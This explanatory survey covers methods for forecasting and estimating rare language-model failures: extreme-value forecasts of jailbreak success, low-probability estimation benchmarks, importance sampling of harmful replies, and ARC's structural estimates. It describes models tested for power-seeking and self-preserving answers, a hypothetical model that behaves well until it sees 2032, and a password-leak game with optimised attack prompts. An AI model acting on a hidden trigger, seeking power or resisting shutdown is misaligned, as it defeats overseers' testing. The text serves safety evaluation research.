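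The shape parameter ξ has a large effect on long extrapolations. Suppose u is the value that one case in a thousand exceeds, and an engineer wants the value that one in a billion exceeds. That value is u + 13.8β if ξ = 0, u + 74β if ξ = 0.2, and u + 4.7β if ξ = −0.2. A small set of tests can't reliably distinguish these shapes, so the extrapolation depends on an assumption about ξ.

### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

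*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. The paper uses a query's elicitation probability, p, to measure how close the query comes to causing a failure. For example, a jailbreak that gets a refusal nearly every time but produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts has a p of 0.1%.

They convert each p into a score,

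ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises and spreads out probabilities near zero and near one. A p of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, and a p of 50% has a score of 0.37. They then assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. In a Gumbel tail, its logarithm is almost a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

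To fit the line, they take the ten highest scores from a test of m queries. The highest gets an estimated S of 1/(m + 1), the next 2/(m + 1), and so on. Ordinary least squares then gives a and b.

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−log n = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has log n − b instead, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Undoing the score turns the forecast back into a probability, e^(−e^(−Q(n))). If P(n) is that probability, substitution gives

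−log P(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log P(n) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst query in a test of 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in a test of 1,000 has one of 1%. Then −log p has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of two-thirds. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 4.61 × 4/9 = 2.05, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is e^(−2.05), or about 13%. (This uses two points instead of ten. Here a = −5.68 and b = −15.58, and the formula with the wrong sign would give 98% for the 1,000 queries whose worst was 1%.)

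| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |
| 1 billion | 67% |

A small change in the data can change these figures a lot. If the worst of the first 100 queries had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 8%, and if it had been 0.05%, the forecast would be 18%.

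Testers can also read the same line in reverse to forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. They can combine elicitation probabilities simulated from the line with those they measured to forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure.

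Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training, since searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. They present the analogy as intuition and test the assumption with experiments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit the answer. They computed the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the network. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The tests used 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments used 10,000 to 90,000.

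For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores in each test, which amounts to a log-normal curve for −log p. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries, while the Gumbel line uses only the worst ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Gumbel line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
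| Fraction of queries above a threshold, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| At least one harmful sentence, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline was least accurate at predicting the fraction of queries above a threshold, where it was typically off by a factor of several thousand. Accurate information about the bulk of the scores helped little in predicting the tail. The baseline also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel line, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

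An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Forecasts within a factor of ten have an error of at most 1, so for the average to reach 1.7, the other 28% must be off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, with averages all below 0.02. Many of the misses may come from confusing one in a billion with one in a million, but that difference matters over billions of queries.

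A model can give the same dangerous information in many ways, so testing for one particular sentence is too narrow. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term. The forecast for the worst query had an average error of 0.17. When no query in the test set produced the term in at least half of its answers but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

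The researchers also tested for behaviour that no user had requested. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) for assistants in fields such as law and sales, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The Gumbel line's average error for the worst prompt was 0.06, half the baseline's. Its relative advantage was smaller, with an error of 0.19 against 0.28, in the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not. A model's choice between two options in an artificial question may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

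### What the forecast assumes

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same pool, which one model had written from one set of instructions. Real users are more varied, and they change their behaviour over time. Attackers adapt to the model, so their queries are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The paper leaves both problems for later work. Its largest deployments were less than a thousand times the size of the tests, so nobody has checked an extrapolation from a thousand queries to a billion.

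Even with a fixed distribution, the line may be wrong because the test hasn't reached the part of the tail that matters. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind that defeats the model's training. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and no curve fitted to them could reveal the rare kind.

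Schwarzer and Niekum analyse these errors mathematically in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They find that part of the error is noise that no change to the model can remove. The method of assigning S to the top scores also makes the forecast slightly too high on average. If the true line is exactly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the actual one. This agrees with the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues observed. Other ways of assigning S can remove the bias, but for a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, no method that uses only the top ten scores in the usual way could reduce the average squared error by more than about half.

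The other errors depend on the model. The forecast is too high if the model's tail is lighter than the Gumbel method assumes, and too low if the tail is heavier. A rare kind of query missing from the test always lowers the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on 85,601 real user prompts that the public WildChat collection marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For each of eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they used 44 test prompts to forecast the highest score in a larger deployment set. Every model's forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend as models grew.

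These conditions are harsher than those of Jones and colleagues, who used at least 100 test queries, and the figures are for the least favourable size for each model. A separate analysis covered the same kind of offensive-word score on one small model, with ten times as many deployment prompts as test prompts. The average forecast was too low from 1,000 test prompts, a little too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. The largest deployment set repeated prompts from a pool about half its size, which may partly explain the last result. Still, an engineer couldn't have known from the test scores whether to raise or lower the forecast.

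Another 2026 check was easier to pass. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to 7,725 harmful queries, using 30% of them to forecast the worst of the other 70%. These are 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, so a random split puts versions of almost every question on both sides, and the deployment set is little more than twice as large as the test set. Success on this split shows that the forecast works for reworded questions, but it doesn't show that the forecast works for new kinds of question.

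The forecast also needs the elicitation probabilities. A tester who samples 100 answers to a query will usually miss any behaviour much rarer than 1%. The probability of one fixed sentence is easy to compute, but it covers only that sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore presents direct estimation of rare probabilities as a complement to forecasting, since better estimates for individual queries could improve the forecast for a whole deployment.

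### Changing the model so that the forecast works

If the scores on common queries carry no information about rare ones, better curve-fitting won't improve the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores fall on the forecast line. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the error. Without constraints, training can reduce the error by making the model worse. In one run the forecast became much more accurate, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. They prevent this by applying only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

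The main experiment was a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Attack prompts optimised against the model made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the average squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to avoid leaks, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than six.

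In the first attempts on real prompts, the measured forecasts improved, but the models collapsed, and most of their replies to ordinary questions consisted of asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 sets of new prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. A model that learns not to begin a reply with the password could reveal it a sentence later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a 4-billion-parameter model by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388, and the trained model in none. The method also requires a large sample of the dangerous kinds of prompt during training, so it can't straighten the part of the tail that contains attacks nobody has thought of.

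Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, using live traffic. Engineers would track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer the model could run before that probability crossed a threshold. Using queries from real users would reduce the problem of unrepresentative tests. However, the forecast would give a warning only if the probability of dangerous behaviour rose gradually. The hypothetical model that behaves well until it sees signs of the year 2032 could have an elicitation probability near zero on every query before then and near one afterwards.

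## Estimating failures too rare to find by testing

Forecasting from near misses requires knowing how near each miss was, but the probabilities involved are often too small to measure by sampling. Running a network on 65,000 inputs without a failure gives an estimate of zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Low-probability estimation aims to distinguish such cases using a feasible number of samples.

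### A benchmark with known answers

Checking an estimate of one in a billion requires knowing the true probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, therefore used language models with one, two and four layers, which are small enough to run billions of times. They gave each model random prompts, took its top-scoring next token, and counted a failure when that token was one they had picked in advance, such as "tree". The chosen token is harmless and stands in for a catastrophe.

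They used eight kinds of prompt, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code and jumbled English words. Each prompt had 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently. For each model and kind of prompt, they ran 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) and recorded how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then chose up to 256 tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs per token. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would find a one-in-a-billion token in about one attempt out of 15,000.

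Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. Several methods often returned zero, which makes that loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other tokens of the same kind. This adjustment uses the true probabilities of those other tokens, which a tester working on a real system wouldn't have.

### Importance sampling

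In importance sampling, a tester draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which failures are common. She then weights each failure by how likely its input is under the real distribution D compared with Q:

P(C(M(x)) = 1) = E[C(M(x)) × D(x)/Q(x)], with x drawn from Q.

Suppose a model fails only when three particular tokens appear in three particular places, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being there. The failure probability is 10⁻⁹. A tester can instead sample prompts in which each of these tokens appears with probability one half, so that an eighth of her prompts cause a failure. To correct for this, she gives each failure a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. In 800 prompts she can expect 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 8 × 10⁻⁹/800 = 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 100 billion prompts to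 be as precise.

The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true probability over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be too low. Suppose a second set of three tokens, equally rare and in the same places, also causes failure without the tester knowing. The true probability is now 2 × 10⁻⁹. Her new distribution makes the second set eight times rarer than before, so she will almost certainly miss it and report 10⁻⁹ with the same 9% error. About once in ten million repetitions she would draw it, its weight would be 8, and her estimate would jump to 1%. These rare jumps bring the average up to the true probability.

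The ideal Q is the real distribution restricted to the inputs that fail. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, and one sample would be enough. But building this Q requires already knowing which inputs fail. Hilton explains that a practical Q should favour failures while covering them broadly, because concentrating on a tiny subset leads to enormous weights.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing Q. One, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, still draws each token separately but raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's score. It uses gradients to measure these effects, adjusts Q, and repeats. It can't capture effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a score that is high only when the last two tokens match.

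Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can. Here Q depends on the whole prompt:

Q(x) is proportional to D(x) × e^(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is the target token's score and T sets how strongly Q favours high scores. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so a program takes a random walk through prompts. It proposes changing one token at a time, guided by the gradient, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes it visit prompts in proportion to Q. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from an automated search for jailbreaks. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way, as long as someone can compute the weights.

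### Recombining ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton's third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, needs no failing inputs. Just before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the final activation, which has 512 entries in these models. Wu and Hilton run the model on n ordinary prompts and split each activation into two parts. Part a is the component along one chosen direction, and part b is the rest. They then pair every a with every b and calculate the share of the n² combinations that would give the target token the highest score.

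Suppose that the token ranks first only when a and b are both unusually high, that each is high on one prompt in 10,000, and that the two are independent. The true probability is then 10⁻⁸. Among 65,536 prompts, about 6.5 have a high a and about 6.5 have a high b, but probably none has both. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 have both high, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁸, as it should be. Checking every combination would take too long, but for each b, the values of a that make the token rank first form a single interval, so a program can sort the a's once and count the matches quickly.

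The advantage depends on both a and b contributing to whether the target token comes top. If a alone determined this, and had to reach a value that only one prompt in 100 million produces, the sample would contain no such a, and no pairing could create one. When a and b contribute equally, the method needs roughly 1/√p samples to estimate a probability of p, compared with 1/p for ordinary sampling. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. Since b has 511 dimensions and a has only one, Wu and Hilton choose a's direction to match the smallest shift from the average activation that would make the target token come top.

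The estimate also requires the parts to be independent. Wu and Hilton first rescale the activations so that a and b are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. For example, a number drawn from a standard bell curve is uncorrelated with its own square but completely determines it. If a common cause made a and b high together, the estimate would be far too low, as with the catastrophe detector's 20 features.

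### Which method did best

Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The table shows each method's average loss over the eight kinds of prompt, where lower is better. The constant guess is the best single number to use for every token.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
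| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest loss at every model size. The Metropolis–Hastings version did better on the larger models, probably because their scores depend more on combinations of tokens. Its loss of 1.48 on the four-layer model is equivalent to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, while the constant guess has a loss equivalent to being about 5 times too low or 36 times too high. The best method therefore improves on the constant guess but still doesn't estimate the probability precisely. Results also varied a lot between kinds of prompt. On the four-layer model, the Metropolis–Hastings version had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that set up a pattern for the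 model to continue and 2.19 on jumbled Spanish.

With many more samples, Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved only up to a point and stayed worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton blame the assumption that a and b are independent, because an uneven split between them would matter less as the sample grew.

They still prefer methods of this kind in principle, because importance sampling has to find inputs that fail. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit value that is easy to compute. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Hilton makes a similar argument about the hypothetical 2032 model. If testers looked inside the network and found that the bad behaviour starts when three neurons fire together, each detecting a different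 clue, they could estimate the chance of that without writing a convincing document from 2032.

The other reason is that estimates that don't depend on failing inputs could give engineers a new way to make failures rarer through training. Adjusting a model to lower an importance sampling estimate means finding inputs that fail and training on them, which is adversarial training.

These arguments are for methods that don't exist yet. Quadratic Logit Decomposition looks only at the final activation, and the method has nothing to recombine if nothing in an ordinary sample even partly resembles the 2032 behaviour. Hilton would like future methods to use the intermediate layers much more. He also grants that the line between the two camps is blurred, since his importance samplers use gradients too.

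### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, keep the idea of working with activations but drop the pairing. They use adaptive multilevel splitting, a technique from statistical physics. Let s be the margin by which the target token's score exceeds the highest other score, so that the token comes top when s reaches zero. For a rare token, s is usually far below zero. With a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

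P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Each factor is the chance of clearing the next threshold after clearing the previous one. None is small, so a modest sample is enough to estimate each.

Parulekar and Liu start with 2,000 activations and set the first threshold at the value that 40% of them exceed. They discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again. To spread the copies out, they move each one through a long series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold. Then they set the next threshold and repeat. At 40% per level, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 13 levels, and estimating one of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23.

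The sampler needs a rule for how likely each activation is, because without one it would drift to activations that no prompt produces. Parulekar and Liu use Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, fitted separately to each rescaled coordinate. The thickness of its tails matters a great deal for some prompts. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, the number of estimates at least a thousand times too low was zero with three degrees of freedom, one with five, six with ten and eleven with a Gaussian. Their default of five is a compromise tuned on more common tokens. Even a good fit may not be enough, since the sampler can settle on extreme activations that don't correspond to any real text.

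Repeating an estimate doesn't reveal these errors, so agreement between runs isn't evidence of accuracy. When Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 targets, the five answers for a token nearly always agreed. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, and the rest came from some tokens being consistently harder than others.

The method also takes 300 to 400 times as long to produce an estimate as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

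### What an underestimate costs

Parulekar and Liu also object to the way Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros. They propose a loss that is finite when the estimate is zero, so that no adjustment is necessary. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. At α = 1.5 the two are equally bad, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. Ignoring ε, some typical errors cost:

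| Error in the estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

They then compared the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, after fixing a bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition that had made it look worse than it was. These are the average losses for the four-layer model:

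| Method | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 707 | 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 380 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 28 | 4,547 |

The methods that won the original comparison come last here, largely because they often found no failing prompt and returned an estimate of zero. The penalty for this depends on ε, which the evaluator chooses. With the value that Parulekar and Liu used for α = 1.5, the penalty for estimating zero is about 30 for a token with a one-in-a-billion probability, and a larger ε would reduce it.

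The ranking of the other two methods depends on α. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does well when underestimates are penalized heavily. Multilevel splitting is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting did clearly better on the one-layer model (17 against 67) and about the same on the two-layer model (51 against 54). At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better at all three sizes.

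A method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice for a safety audit, and Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for catastrophic risks. But a method that overestimates on harmless tokens in small models won't necessarily do so elsewhere. The bias comes from a false independence assumption, which could cause underestimates in another network.

The benchmark's answers are uncertain too, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should be the top output only about four times in 2³² runs. Its measured frequency therefore has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the rarest tokens, multilevel splitting no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition everywhere at α = 1.5. On the two larger models, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better on tokens with probabilities above about one in two million.

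### The risk of a single query

In these experiments the prompts are random, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Chatbots also sample their answers at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues fix the query and estimate the probability that the model's reply is harmful.

They began by asking five safety-trained models the same 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, and had another model judge the replies. The table compares a single reply, built from the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled ones:

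| Model | Questions with a harmful single reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have flagged some of these replies by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the questions. But if the judge is equally reliable for every model, the figure for Olmo-3 shows that its error rate can't be much more than about 2 in 100,000 replies. Errors at that rate would account for only a small part of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

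Sampling 10,000 replies to every question is slow, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the replies. They make an altered copy of the model that is more willing to misbehave, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sample k replies from the copy and weight each harmful one by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and the copy:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ)/P_copy(xᵢ).

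Here h(x) is 1 if the judge labels reply x harmful and 0 otherwise. The copy must be able to produce every reply that the original can, or the estimate would omit some failures.

Each weight is a product over all the tokens in a reply, so long replies make the weights unstable. If each token of a 500-token reply is 1% less likely under the original than under the copy, the weight is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. If each is 5% less likely, it is about 7 × 10⁻¹². A handful of replies can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the copy's predictions with the original's, and by switching to the original after the first part of the reply. Every token after the switch has the same probability under both, so it doesn't change the weight. They use a tenth of the questions to choose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point together, so as to get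 the steadiest estimates.

The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful reply. The method also worked for two kinds of misbehaviour on innocent questions, flattery and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the misbehaviour was rarest.

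The comparison left out questions for which 10,000 samples had produced no harmful reply, so it tests the method only down to risks of about 10⁻⁴. Nobody has checked the method on much rarer failures. Angell and colleagues report risks as low as 5 × 10⁻¹² for some questions, but if the copy missed the most likely kind of harmful reply to such a question, the estimate would be far too low, and nobody could tell from the results.

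Small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. The paraphrases that Angell and colleagues used for their forecast weren't attempts to trick the models, but for one question, the worst of the 25 raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. A risk estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user words the same question differently.

### Larger models, natural inputs and longer behaviour

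The benchmark results come from models with at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say they haven't tested whether their method's accuracy, or its assumption about tails, holds at modern scale. Researchers have used importance sampling on replies with larger models, which have billions of parameters, but it requires access to the weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems unless the company cooperates.

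Methods that search through prompts have trouble with natural inputs. Token-gradient importance sampling assumes that tokens are independent, but in real prompts each word depends on the others. Wu and Hilton suggest adapting the methods to prompts drawn from a separate language model. Methods based on activations don't need the probability of each prompt, but they do need a sample of typical prompts, which may not represent future use.

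A small test can miss every query of a rare, dangerous kind, even if it accurately measures the risk of each query it includes. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with methods that search over queries.

The activation methods have no obvious extension to behaviour longer than one token. A reply of 500 tokens passes through 500 final activations, each of which depends on the tokens already chosen. Wu and Hilton admit that their single-token events are unrealistic, since a company worried about one word could filter it out. They note that one could test for a longer event, such as "the model writes buggy code", by asking another model whether the code has bugs. The estimate would then include the judging model's mistakes. If that model wrongly flags one reply in a million, no method that relies on it can show a failure rate of one in a billion.

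Two papers sample whole replies without building an altered model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a random walk over complete texts that favours extreme scores. They tested it on the readability of stories from a small TinyStories model, which is very different from a safety failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw only from the original model. At intervals, they shift the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that look more likely to end in the rare event. For example, they might replace one such reply with ten copies, each with a tenth of its weight, so that the copying doesn't distort the estimate. In tests on safety-related tasks with small and large models, they found this more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. The method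 can help only if a reply shows some sign of the rare event before it ends.

Estimating rare failures is even harder for agents. Angell and colleagues give a version of their estimator for conversations, but it needs a simulated user, and the importance weights multiply over every turn. Hilton says that a complete method would also have to handle a model that runs programs and reads the results, and agrees that this sounds "scarily ambitious". His team has gone back to much simpler networks with random weights, where it hopes to calculate probabilities directly from the networks' structure.

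## Calculating failure rates from a network's structure

Hilton's team works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is trying to calculate failure rates from a network's weights instead of running the network and counting failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose researchers study a catastrophe detector C and find that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. They also study the model and find that the conditions are independent on inputs from D. If each condition holds for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see this happen once. The researchers only have to measure the three separate rates and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

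A million runs for each condition would produce only about one hit, so the answer would be rough. With a hundred million runs per condition, they could measure each rate to within about 10% and still use about three billion times fewer runs than the tester. But the saving holds only if the independence is real, as with the detector with 20 features.

### The presumption of independence

ARC usually can't show that two parts of a calculation are independent. Its method, heuristic estimation, is to presume that they are until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and then to correct the estimate. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a logical formula over five variables, each of which is true or false with equal probability:

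(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Each clause fails only if all three of its parts are false, so it holds with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, the whole formula would be true with probability (7/8)³, or 67%. In fact, 20 of the 32 possible combinations make it true, or 62.5%. The estimate is a little too high because no two of these clauses can fail together. For both to fail, some variable would have to be both true and false.

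Other structure matters more. Suppose a formula has 100 clauses, and one variable appears in 20 of them, never with a "not". Presuming the clauses are independent gives an estimate of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. But whenever that variable is true, all 20 clauses hold. Averaging separate estimates for when the variable is true and when it is false gives about 11.5 in a million, seven times as much. An estimator can keep improving in this way, but it never rules out structure that nobody has noticed.

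### Following a distribution through the layers

To apply this to a neural network, ARC starts with the distribution of the inputs and estimates, layer by layer, how the values inside the network are distributed, without running the network on any inputs.

Each layer has two steps. The first multiplies the values by a matrix of weights W. If the values have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (which records how much each value varies and how each pair varies together), the results have exactly mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. The second step applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The usual method for this step is to approximate the values' distribution as a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, then calculate the mean and covariance of the function's outputs.

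Take a single neuron whose input Z is a standard Gaussian. Its output is A = max(Z, 0). Half of the time A is zero, and integrating over the other half gives

- mean of A = 1/√(2π) = 0.399
- mean of A² = 1/2
- variance of A = 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

Suppose a second neuron doubles A, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU. The input to this ReLU has mean 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202 and variance 4 × 0.341 = 1.363. Treating this input as Gaussian gives, without any sampling, an average output of 0.372, which is about 6% below the exact value of 0.396.

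The estimate is much less accurate in the tail. The second neuron's output exceeds 5 only when Z exceeds 3, which has a probability of 0.135%. A Gaussian with mean −0.202 and variance 1.363 exceeds 5 with a probability of about four in a million, which is about 320 times too low. The estimate is wrong because A isn't Gaussian. Its distribution piles up at zero on one side and stretches out on the other, and the mean and variance don't capture this skew.

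Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness. All cumulants from the third order up are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Cumulant propagation carries all the cumulants up to a chosen maximum order K through the network. K = 1 is called mean propagation and K = 2 covariance propagation. The amount of computation rises steeply with K, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many of them are duplicates.

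Width helps because a neuron in a wide network adds up the outputs of many others, and such sums tend to be close to Gaussian. If a neuron adds 256 independent copies of A with equal weights, the sum's skewness (its lopsidedness) is 0.10, compared with 1.64 for A itself. Even that small skewness makes a value more than three standard deviations above the mean nearly half again as likely as under a Gaussian, so the third cumulant still matters for rare events.

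### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges its estimates against random sampling. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that a method based on the network's structure can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

In symbols, let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, with the catastrophe detector built in. Its input has two parts, a context c and the rest, x. For every architecture M there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network and

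E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the error that the tester would have with N = 1/ε² runs. The context prevents π from being just the answer, copied out in advance. Because π has to work for a context chosen at random from a huge number of them, it can't list all the answers, so it has to describe how the network works.

G must also be mechanistic, a condition for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, while sampling generalizes from examples. ARC describes an estimator whose explanation of a network implies an average output of zero. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, all of which return 1. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because its explanation now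 accounts for those 100 inputs but includes no structural reason for the others to resemble them. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can return an average of 1.

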